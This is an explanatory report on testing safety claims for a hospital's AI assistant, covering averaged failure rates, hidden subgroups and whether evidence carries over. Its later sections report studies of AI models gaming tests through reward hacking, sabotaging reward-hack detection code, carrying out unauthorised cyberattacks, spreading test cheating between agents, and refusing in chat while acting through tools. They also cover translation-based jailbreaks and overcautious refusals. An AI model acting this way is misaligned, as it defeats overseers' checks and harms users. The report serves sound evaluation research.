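| Urgency advice for patients | When a message describes the signs of a listed emergency, the model misses it in fewer than 1 in 5,000 cases. | The patient describes the signs, in English. | Members of the public describe scripted illnesses in their own words and say what they would do next. |

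The developer would also make claims about dangers such as biological weapons. The hospital has no tests to add to these claims, but it must keep the assumptions behind them true. One assumption might be that nobody trains the model further.

For the other claims, a simple sum shows how much the hospital gains from the developer's work. Let *p* be the failure rate when the assumption holds, and *q* the share of requests for which it doesn't. Then

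*P*(failure) ≤ *p* + *q*

The sum counts every request that breaks the assumption as a failure, because the developer's evidence does not cover it. The hospital wants fewer than 1 wrong dose in 10,000. Subtracting the developer's rate of 1 in 50,000 means the assumption may fail in at most 1 request in 12,500. By the rule of three, the hospital would have to examine about 37,500 requests without finding one that breaks the assumption. That is more than the 30,000 trials it would need to test the doses directly, although each request is easier to check than a dose.

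The hospital does better if its software enforces the assumption. It can give nurses a form with a box for the child's weight in kilograms and have the software insert the dosing rule from the pharmacy's list. An engineer can then inspect the code to confirm that every request includes a rule for the drug the nurse chose. A nurse could still type a weight in pounds, so the form should reject weights that are implausible for the child's age. Tests in the simulated ward would show how often mistakes still get through. Layering therefore saves the most work where the hospital can make an assumption true by design.

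Layering evidence saves less work for summaries. If 2% of records contain scanned handwriting and the hospital doesn't send them to a person, the sum rises to just over 2%, about a hundred times the developer's rate. The base claim also covers only finding a fact on request, while a summary requires judgement about which facts matter. Most of the evidence for summaries has to come from the doctors' comparison.

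The developer's evidence helps least with urgency advice, which the hospital will have to test almost as much as if it had no such evidence. People in Bean and colleagues' trial often left out necessary information, so the hospital cannot assume that patients will describe their signs. The hospital also offers the app in Portuguese, which the base claim does not cover.

When the developer updates the model, all three base claims lapse until the developer repeats its tests, and the hospital's three claims lapse with them. The hospital may not know about the update. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside developers may change a model without notice, so a system's owner cannot assume that the configuration it tested will stay fixed. The FDA asks how device makers should detect such changes. According to Arnold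 & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering responses that range from a note in the company's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change, with plans agreed in advance as one option.

The layers let staff work out which tests to repeat after a change. If the model is updated, the hospital can still use its figures for how many records contain handwriting and how often nurses type pounds, because these are facts about the hospital. The results with patients no longer hold, because a new model may ask different questions and so change what patients report. If the hospital begins to scan its old paper files, the base claims still hold and only the claim about summaries lapses.

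### Unstated assumptions and shared faults

An integrator can check only the assumptions that the supplier wrote down. A chip supplier can list its assumptions because its engineers designed the chip and know what it depends on, but a model developer discovers much of what its model can do only after training. The developer may not know that the model's accuracy on doses depends on sentence order or falls after a long conversation, in which case it cannot warn a hospital that uses the model.

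A model may also behave differently once a company combines it with documents and tools. In the retrieval experiments described earlier, one model fell to last place in the safety ranking when it was given documents. A master file that reported only its result without documents would have been accurate, but would have misled anyone building an assistant with retrieval. Tools can make a model's errors more dangerous even if the model behaves as before. If the hospital lets the assistant send orders straight to the pharmacy, the assistant's rate of wrong doses may stay the same, but a nurse no longer sees each dose before the order goes out.

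The remedy is to test the finished assistant as well as its parts, but this reduces the saving. If the hospital suspects that any combination could undo the developer's results, it has to test each use almost from the beginning. Layering is worthwhile only where the base claims mostly still hold when the parts are combined into the product.

Layers of protection can also fail together. Suppose the assistant gives a dangerous answer to 1 request in 1,000, and the hospital adds a second model that misses 1 dangerous answer in 100. If their mistakes are independent, a dangerous answer gets through in 1 request in 100,000. If the second model tends to miss the same mistakes the assistant makes, the rate could stay close to 1 in 1,000. McDermid and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data will probably share limitations, and that two adapted versions of one model may too. For doses,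 the hospital could avoid this with a checker that is not a language model, such as pharmacy software with a fixed maximum for each drug.

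## How averages hide narrow failures

Every failure rate in the hospital's table of claims is an average. A developer's figure of 1 wrong dose in 50,000 averages over adults and children, and over common and rare drugs, but a hospital that relies on it may treat mostly children, for whom the rate could be higher. A broader claim averages over more kinds of request, so a failure confined to one kind is easier to miss.

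Suppose a tester gives an assistant 10,000 requests, 200 of which concern patients on dialysis. The assistant fails on 80 of those 200 and on 20 of the other 9,800. With 100 failures in total, the tester can truthfully report that the assistant is 99% safe, even though it is only 60% safe on requests about dialysis patients. In a kidney clinic where half the requests concern dialysis, the same assistant would be only about 80% safe.

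Testers call a subset of cases that share a feature a slice. If slice *i* makes up a share *w<sub>i</sub>* of the requests and fails at a rate *r<sub>i</sub>*, the overall failure rate is

*R* = Σ *w<sub>i</sub>* *r<sub>i</sub>*

Therefore, no slice can fail more often than *R* / *w<sub>i</sub>*. If the overall failure rate is 1%, a slice that holds half the requests can fail at most 2% of the time, but a slice that holds one request in a hundred could fail every time. To guarantee from the average alone that the smaller slice fails less than once in 1,000 requests, the tester would need an overall failure rate below 1 in 100,000.

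### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model for detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Its overall score was 0.87, meaning it ranked a random X-ray with the condition above a random X-ray without it 87% of the time. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The model scored 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one.

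Four in five pneumothorax cases in the test had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The model did worst on untreated patients, whose condition can kill them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, meaning that the data contain unlabelled subgroups, so nobody calculates separate results for them.

They found a similar pattern in a model that detects hip fractures. It caught 98.1% of 643 fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones, which made up 6% of the fractures and about a third of the misses. Not every weak subgroup is dangerous, however. A third model did much worse on worn joints than on other bone and joint abnormalities, but the researchers thought this unlikely to matter clinically. These models are old, but any test set with unlabelled subgroups can mislead in the same way.

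### Urgency advice from ChatGPT Health

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested a real product that, like the hospital's assistant, advises patients on urgency. They did so within days of its launch in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with findings such as blood results and one without. The researchers then varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care, and whether someone had played down the symptoms, which gave 16 variants of each version. In half the cases only one level of urgency was correct. The results for those cases were:

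| Correct advice | Responses | Correct responses | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 45 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 119 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 123 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 31 | 48% |
| All levels | 480 | 318 | 66% |

The 66% figure hides poor results at both ends of the scale, where errors have very different consequences. ChatGPT Health was too cautious with people who could have stayed at home, though it sent none of them to an emergency department. In 33 of the 64 responses to emergencies, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

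The 52% figure for missed emergencies is itself an average over only two conditions. ChatGPT Health gave advice that was not urgent enough in 28 of 32 responses about a severe asthma attack and in 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a separate test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, it missed none of 128 cases. Including those cases would cut the figure to 17%, so "it misses half of all emergencies" is also a poor summary.

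The asthma result may also depend on the format of the question and answer. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same four emergency case descriptions to six other models. With the original prompt, which required the models to choose one of four letters, they under-rated the urgency in 17% of responses. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer in prose, the figure was 50%. It fell to 21% when the models answered the rewritten cases with a letter. In every prose answer counted as under-rating the urgency, the model had advised the patient to be seen the same day, which the graders classed as "within 24–48 hours".

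The original study classified the asthma case as needing the emergency department, but a doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers did not agree. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so they have not refuted the original result. However, every model scored badly on the asthma case without test results, in every format, which could mean that the models share a weakness or that the answer key is too strict. Breaking down an average shows where scores are low, and someone still has to check whether the answers or the answer key are wrong.

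### Safety by language

Language is one of the most studied slices, and the results have changed quickly. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts a 2023 experiment in which Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English prompts into languages with little training data. This raised the rate at which the prompts got past a leading model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a paper on safety testing in Korean and English, also reruns a similar test on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026, using 81,900 responses to harmful prompts in ten languages. It compares the rates of unsafe responses in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese with those in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. The gap between the two groups had largely closed for the leading models. The paper reports a gap within one percentage point for all models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google,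 although it lists Gemini 3 Pro at 2.8. The gap was 8.8 points for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4 for the small model Llama 3.1-8B. Averaging over languages therefore hides little about most of the leading models but a great deal about Llama.

Testers also can't assume that models are safest in English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. Even a separate failure rate for each language can hide differences, because a model may fail at similar rates in two languages but on different prompts. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) compared 12 South Asian languages and found that safety judgements on the same prompt agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time.

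### How AILuminate forms a grade

AILuminate, a benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, reports both an average and results for parts of the test. It covers 12 hazards, from violent crime to unqualified advice about health or money. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the official test has 1,000 prompts for each hazard in each language. A group of language models judges whether each response violates the benchmark's rules.

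*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) grades a system by the percentage of its responses that violate the rules. MLCommons compares this violation rate with a reference rate, which is the worse of the two best results from small models that anyone can download. A system is "Very Good" if its rate is at most half the reference rate, "Good" if the two are similar, and "Poor" if its rate is at least three times the reference rate. "Excellent" requires a rate of at most 0.1%, regardless of the reference rate.

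MLCommons applies this rule to each hazard separately, then to all 12,000 responses together for the overall grade. Help with a chemical weapon counts as much toward that grade as investment advice without a disclaimer, because every hazard has the same number of prompts and so makes up a twelfth of the overall score, however severe or common it is.

A system can therefore get a high overall grade and a low grade for one hazard. Suppose the reference system violates the rules in 1% of responses for every hazard (the figures are invented). Another system has no violations for eleven hazards but violates the rules in 5% of responses for the twelfth. With the same number of responses for each hazard, its overall rate is 0.42%, less than half the reference's, so its overall grade is "Very Good". Its rate for the twelfth hazard is five times the reference's, so its grade there is "Poor". A buyer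 who opens the detailed report will see both grades. But Ghosh and colleagues intend the overall grade for non-technical people deciding whether to buy or release a system, and they may not open that report.

Each hazard grade is also an average. The category for specialised advice combines medicine, law, finance and elections, and it mainly penalises advice that lacks a disclaimer. Ghosh and colleagues list inaccurate medical advice among the hazards the benchmark leaves out, so an assistant that gave the hospital's patients wrong doses but suggested consulting a doctor could still pass. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that the tests have only "negative predictive power", meaning that a bad result reveals a weakness but a good one does not show that a model is safe. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several leading models with good AILuminate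 grades all did worse when testers used prompts designed to get round their safeguards.

### Mean, worst slice or weighted harm

Someone who has results for every slice still has to decide how to compare two systems. The usual choices are the mean over all requests, the result for the worst slice, and a mean that weights each slice by its expected traffic and by how much harm a failure does. Suppose the hospital is choosing between two assistants for its urgency advice and expects 10,000 patients (again, the figures are invented):

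| Complaint | Patients | Harm per failure | Failures of A | Failures of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 8,000 | 1 | 160 (2%) | 960 (12%) |
| Needs same-day care | 1,800 | 10 | 54 (3%) | 72 (4%) |
| Emergency | 200 | 100 | 20 (10%) | 4 (2%) |
| All | 10,000 | | 234 (2.3%) | 1,036 (10.4%) |

A has a far better mean result than B, even though it mishandles 20 emergencies and B mishandles only 4. A missed stroke and a needless appointment each count as one failure in the mean.

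The worst-slice rule also favours A, because A's worst rate is 10% and B's is 12%. But B does worst on minor complaints, where it sends people to a doctor unnecessarily. ChatGPT Health was likewise least accurate for people who could have stayed at home, so a report on the urgency level where it did worst would have drawn attention to excessive caution instead of missed emergencies. The rule's result also depends on how finely someone divides the cases, since ChatGPT Health did worse on asthma alone than on any of the four urgency levels.

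Weighting by harm favours B, with a total of 2,080 against 2,700 for A. This assumes that a missed emergency is 100 times as bad as a needless appointment. If the hospital considers it 50 times as bad, A has the lower total, 1,700 against 1,880. The traffic figures are also uncertain, and they will change if people hear that the app is good for chest pain. Weighting also lets a vendor offset extra missed emergencies by reducing needless appointments, a trade that many patients would reject.

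In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusals. If the index measured only refusals, a model that refused everything would rank first. AILuminate has this problem because it does not measure whether responses are useful. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes separate rates so that readers can apply their own weights. In its tests, 5.7% of attacks seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and the model cheated in 8.0% of ordinary tasks.

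The hospital could avoid some of these problems by combining the rules. It could set a maximum failure rate for emergencies, reject any assistant that exceeds it, and then use weighted harm to choose among the rest. It would still have to decide which slices need a maximum, and it could only set one for a slice it knows about.

### Searching for slices that nobody listed

Some narrow failures are hard to predict. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on the case of a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. It displayed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 variants without test results. When the researchers added normal blood results, which have no bearing on the danger, it never displayed the banner. Few testers would have thought to list "suicidal patients with normal blood tests" as a category.

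Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find such slices. Experts can list subgroups in advance and label the test cases, but they will miss any subgroup they did not think of. They can also look for patterns in a model's errors, which is how the radiologist noticed the chest drains, but they may overlook a rare one. Or an algorithm can group cases that the model represents in similar ways, and experts can inspect the clusters with many errors. This worked well on the pneumothorax cases, where 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On the bone and joint X-rays, the clusters barely separated the subgroups.

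*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests why clustering can miss failures. Training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences in how the X-ray was taken. If that variation causes errors, clusters based on the network's representations may not reveal it. Hospital records often omit it too.

For language models, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* describes a more recent automated method. The researchers collected 1.9 million responses to harmful prompts in ten languages and fitted a statistical model that separates four influences on whether a response is unsafe:

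- how robust the AI model is in general;
- how hard the prompt is to handle safely in any language;
- how hard the language is for AI models to process;
- an additional gap for that particular prompt in that particular language.

The last of these points to narrow failures. A large gap might show, for example, that models handle a question about explosives safely in most languages but not in Swahili. The method predicted unsafe responses with a score of 0.94 on the scale used for the X-ray models, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. It still scored 0.875 on a language that the researchers had left out, whereas predictions from simple failure rates failed. But it can find failures only among the prompts and languages in the data, so it would not have found the effect of normal blood results on the crisis banner.

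A slice can even be a single prompt, because a model may answer the same question safely one time and unsafely the next. If a prompt produces a dangerous answer 5% of the time, a tester who runs it once has a 95% chance of missing the problem, and one who runs it 20 times still has a 36% chance. Because running every prompt that often is expensive, *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes a short test of every prompt, followed by many repeats of the prompts that seem most likely to hide a failure, judging by the first results.

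Other researchers are trying to shorten tests, which could make narrow failures harder to find. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models. For several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's full score, at 1% to 3% of the usual cost. Ten questions can track an average well, but they cannot cover 12 hazards, let alone each hazard in several languages. The results also offer some support for averages, since three broad factors explained most of the differences between models. Scores on many slices may therefore rise and fall together, but safety testers need to find the exceptions.

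### Slices that look bad by chance

The main objection to examining many slices is that some will look bad by luck. Suppose an assistant fails on exactly 1% of requests of every kind, so that it has no weak slices at all. A tester divides 10,000 test requests into 200 slices of 50. The chance that a given slice contains three or more failures is

1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup> − 50(0.01)(0.99<sup>49</sup>) − 1,225(0.01<sup>2</sup>)(0.99<sup>48</sup>) ≈ 1.4%

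With 200 slices, the tester should expect about three with a failure rate of 6% or more, at least six times the true rate. Someone who searches for the worst slice and publishes it therefore has about a 94% chance of reporting a failure rate that alarming.

Luck can't explain the dialysis example at the start. At the overall rate of 1%, a slice of 200 requests would have about two failures, and the assistant had 80. Luck is harder to rule out when slices are small and differences moderate. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports both kinds of result. A small Llama model gave no unsafe responses to 75 English prompts but gave 35 unsafe responses to 375 prompts in five other languages, a difference that would be hard to attribute to luck. In the same test, the unsafe rate for one group of Yoruba prompts was 24%, but this is based on six responses that another AI model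 labelled unsafe and no Yoruba speaker checked.

When there are many slices, one remedy is to require stronger evidence before flagging any one of them. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted chance of a false alarm by the number of slices. For 200 slices and an overall chance of 5%, the threshold for each slice is 0.025%, which here means at least five failures in 50. This prevents most false alarms but also misses real problems. A slice with a true failure rate of 5%, five times the average, would reach five failures only about 10% of the time.

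It is usually better to treat the first search's results as suspicions and test them on new cases. The tester could write 500 new requests for each of the three worst slices, which is enough to distinguish a true failure rate of 1% (about 5 failures per slice) from one of 6% (about 30). This takes 1,500 more tests, compared with 100,000 for testing all 200 slices as thoroughly. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) likewise calls for separating the search for weak slices from the validation of its findings. The new cases need checking too, because an automated search can produce an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key and record it as a model failure, as *ProbeLLM* (2026) warns.

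Testers can also name the most important group of cases before they see any results. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) took as its main outcome how often chatbots underestimated the urgency of emergencies, and reported accuracy at the other urgency levels separately. The chatbots made this error 23 times, each time with high confidence. Because the researchers chose the outcome in advance, they could not have picked it because the results looked bad.

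A small slice can also look safe by chance. By the rule of three, a slice with no failures in 50 requests could still have a failure rate of nearly 6%. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race on ChatGPT Health's advice, but their data were compatible with the tool underrating urgency anywhere from 8 percentage points less often to 14 points more often for Black patients than for white patients. Settling the question would take many more cases or a way to pool results from similar slices.

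## Whether evidence from one use carries over to another

Suppose the hospital has tested its assistant on 3,000 questions in English but only 50 in Portuguese. The English results are evidence about Portuguese-speaking patients only if the assistant's behaviour in English predicts its behaviour in Portuguese. Carry-over is the degree to which evidence from one use supports a claim about another. One broad test is enough if carry-over is high between most uses, but each use needs its own test if carry-over is low.

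Employers and psychologists spent decades on the same question about aptitude tests for people.

### The dispute over employment tests

For much of the twentieth century, personnel psychologists believed that an employer had to validate a test separately for each job and workplace, by comparing workers' test scores with their performance. The same kind of test might predict performance well among clerks at one company and hardly at all among clerks at another. Psychologists concluded that the jobs must differ in ways that job descriptions did not capture.

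Frank Schmidt and John Hunter (1977) argued in *Development of a General Solution to the Problem of Validity Generalization* that much of this variation came from the small size of the studies. If a test's true correlation with performance is *ρ*, the results of studies with *n* workers will scatter around it with a standard deviation of about

(1 − *ρ*<sup>2</sup>) / √(*n* − 1)

Suppose the true correlation is 0.25 at every employer, and each employer studies 68 workers. The observed correlations will have a standard deviation of 0.11, so about 95% of them will fall between 0.03 and 0.47. One employer will decide that the test is useless and another that it is excellent, even though it works equally well for both.

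Schmidt and Hunter also corrected for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings as a measure of performance, and for the narrow range of scores among the people studied. An employer sees the performance only of the people it hired, most of whom scored well, which makes the link between scores and performance look weaker than it is. After these corrections, the real variation between workplaces was far smaller than psychologists had assumed, and an employer could often rely on studies done elsewhere.

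Later research supported the general idea but found that the tests predicted performance less well than Schmidt and Hunter had thought. In 1998 they put the corrected correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, put it at 0.31. Earlier analysts had often corrected for a narrowed range of scores in studies of existing employees, where the narrowing is usually slight. The lower estimate means that the test accounts for about 10% of the variation in performance, rather than about 26%.

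AI testers could repeat the mistakes of both sides in this dispute by relying on small studies, which can make related uses look unrelated, or by applying generous corrections, which can make a weak relationship look strong. The tests also carried over between jobs partly because people who are strong in one mental ability tend to be strong in others. The safety of AI systems may not follow this pattern across uses.

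### Correlations among safety benchmarks

Models that do well on one safety benchmark don't reliably do well on others, which suggests that safety is not a single trait. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety. The capability benchmarks mostly ranked the models in similar orders, and models that ranked high on knowledge also ranked high on reasoning so consistently that the tests hardly distinguished the two. Safety benchmarks often ranked the models differently, even when they were meant to measure the same thing, such as bias or refusal, and some of their correlations were negative.

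Scoring method was about twice as good as subject at predicting whether two benchmarks would agree. Some tests seemed to measure something other than their stated subject. BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, asks questions such as which of two people is strong when the text doesn't say who is. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model may get this wrong because of poor reasoning as well as prejudice. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ ranked models more the way reasoning tests do than the way other bias tests do. Developers often report it as their only measure of bias.

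A statistical search for a common factor gave a similar result. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the differences between models on eight safety benchmarks and fitted the data poorly. Three factors explained 77%: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. A hospital that chose the strictest model would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the model gives patients true answers, and the model would probably refuse more harmless questions.

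Tests of refusal do appear to share a common factor. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. In the multilingual data behind *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, a single factor dominated responses across types of harm. A model that refuses to help with fraud in a chat is therefore likely to refuse to help with explosives in a chat too, though there may be rare exceptions.

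Benchmarks for agents agree less. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ranked 18 models on three of them. One tests how well a model judges whether recorded actions were unsafe, another whether it follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in its data, and the third whether it carries out harmful tasks. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22. Eighteen models were too few to look for a common factor reliably. However, results on the harmful-task benchmark correlated at 0.72 with those on a separate test of harmful requests, after adjusting for the models' general knowledge.

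Small samples, which had hidden a relationship in the employment studies, created an apparent one here. When Wang and colleagues had data on only seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless actions seemed much worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

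Even if models' failure rates in a test correlated perfectly with their failure rates on a hospital ward, the hospital could not assume that the rates were the same. If every model failed ten times as often on the ward as in the test, the test would rank the models correctly but understate each failure rate tenfold. A claim that one assistant is safer than another can therefore still hold in a new setting where a claim that either one fails less than once in 1,000 requests does not.

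### Narrow training with broad effects

Correlations compare different models, but researchers can also look for links within one model by changing its behaviour in one use and checking what happens in others. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as what to do about boredom or a bad marriage, while the original model gave none. For the newer GPT-4.1, the share of such answers was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

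Betley and colleagues did not see the effect when they trained the model on secure code, or when the training examples contained the same insecure code but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The code alone was therefore not the cause. They suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers mattered, so that the model learned something broader than how to write insecure code.

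This is the best evidence that behaviour in unrelated uses can share a cause, but a shared cause does not guarantee that a test in one use will reveal a problem in another. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a standard refusal test could have missed the change. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but they did not show the same broad misalignment. In another experiment, the bad behaviour appeared only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, so a tester who never used the trigger would not have seen it.

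The effect was also stronger for questions that resembled the training data, for instance when the model had to answer in the format of a computer program. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) confirmed that misalignment varied between questions. They could partly predict the pattern from the model's internal activity on those questions before the narrow training. Testers with access to the model's internals might use such measurements to choose which uses to check first.

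Developers do not usually train their products to write insecure code, but they can accidentally reward cheating. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is graded to get a good score without doing the task properly. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied its effects in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training process. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials.

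Anthropic then gave the model safety training based on ordinary chat prompts. Afterwards, the model behaved well in tests that resembled chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A hospital that checked only the model's conversation would have approved a model that might still sabotage its software. More varied safety training helped, and so did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. With that instruction, the model still cheated but did not become misaligned more widely. As in the experiments on insecure code, the model's behaviour elsewhere depended on how the training framed the narrow task.

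Later studies disagree about how common this spread is. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, reported some misalignment outside Anthropic's training process. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the model cheated and sometimes found new ways to cheat in unfamiliar settings, but did not become broadly misaligned. The Anthropic study prepared its model with documents about cheating, while this one used only reinforcement learning (training by reward), which may explain part of the difference.

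Qi, Wright and colleagues offer more evidence of a link in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. Their model never carried out unauthorised cyberattacks before they trained it on tasks whose grading it could exploit. They consider reward hacking a plausible cause of incidents in which models carried out such attacks. After Claude models broke into outside companies' systems, Anthropic acknowledged that its broad audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. It responded partly by adding narrower tests aimed directly at the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that a model can solve only by leaving the permitted scope.

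### Refusals in chat and actions through tools

A chatbot that refuses to reveal a patient's record may still fetch it when someone connects the chatbot to the records system. *AgentHarm* (2024), the benchmark of harmful agent tasks in the comparison above, found that models refused more often in chat than in similar tasks with tools. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports that in another early study, a browser agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful goals when people reworded the requests, although the model refused the same requests in chat. Without rewording, attacks succeeded 12% of the time against the chatbot and 74% of the time against the browser agent.

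Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, separated the steps between chat and action. They gave eight open models the same harmful requests in an ordinary chat, then with tools visible but an instruction to reply in prose, and finally with an instruction to use the tools. The models refused this share of requests:

| Model | Chat | Tools visible, reply in prose | Instructed to use tools |
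|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B look equally safe in chat, but with tools Gemma refused about eight times as often as Llama. The models' safety ranking in chat only weakly matched their ranking with tools, so even the claim that one model is safer than another did not carry over well.

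The models still recognised harmful requests in both settings, since Rodríguez and colleagues could distinguish them from harmless ones using the models' internal activity. With tools, however, a request had to look more harmful before a model refused it, and refusals often did not carry over. The researchers scored refusals differently in the two settings. They also switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could, so the gaps might be smaller in products that let models reason first.

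In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested five open models, including Llama-3.1-70B from the table above, on harmful requests in chat and on matching requests with tools. The tools were for healthcare, finance, education and law, and one of them retrieved patient records. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the requests refused in chat led to an unsafe action when the model had tools. Command R had the lowest rate, mainly because it rarely used tools. It used one for 11% of all harmful requests, and every one of those actions was unsafe. If a hospital modified this model to use tools more readily, the model could lose most of its apparent safety.

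The product's instructions also changed the results. A safety reminder cut the share of refused requests that led to unsafe actions from 25% to 3% for Gemma-3-27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. This supports testing the finished product, because a hospital could not have predicted from the chat result or the model's name how much a reminder would help.

Stronger models can have the same problem. Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models from leading developers, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six sometimes refused a request in words while using a tool to carry it out. This happened 219 times even with instructions to check that each action was authorised. Such cases were a small share of the study's 17,420 runs, but a test based only on the final answers would have counted them as safe.

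One explanation is that tool results distract a model from the request. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), models that work with images and text refused less often when they used tools. Showing the models the original request and image again before their final answer partly restored the refusals. The gap may therefore shrink as developers train models on tool use, as the gap between languages has for most leading models. A hospital would have to measure the gap again for each new model.

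### Behaviour among other agents and people

Other agents can change a model's behaviour too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code that tricked the test. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

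Cheating also carried over to new problems, but mainly within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on a second problem where no teammate's work was visible, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work on either problem. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem followed the rule. Cheating may not have carried over there because nothing in those networks marked the cheats as accepted.

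Betley and colleagues' training changed the model, but Vaid left the models unchanged, so the cause was what the agents had read. When one sentence in the instructions told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. The effect also depended on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks involved programming, so the rates may not apply to a hospital. But the results show that testing an agent alone can give poor evidence of how it will behave in a team.

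A model's test results can fail to carry over to real use because of the people using it, even if the model's behaviour does not change. In the randomised trial by Bean and colleagues, the models alone did far better than members of the public using them on the same scenarios, so harder cases cannot explain the difference.

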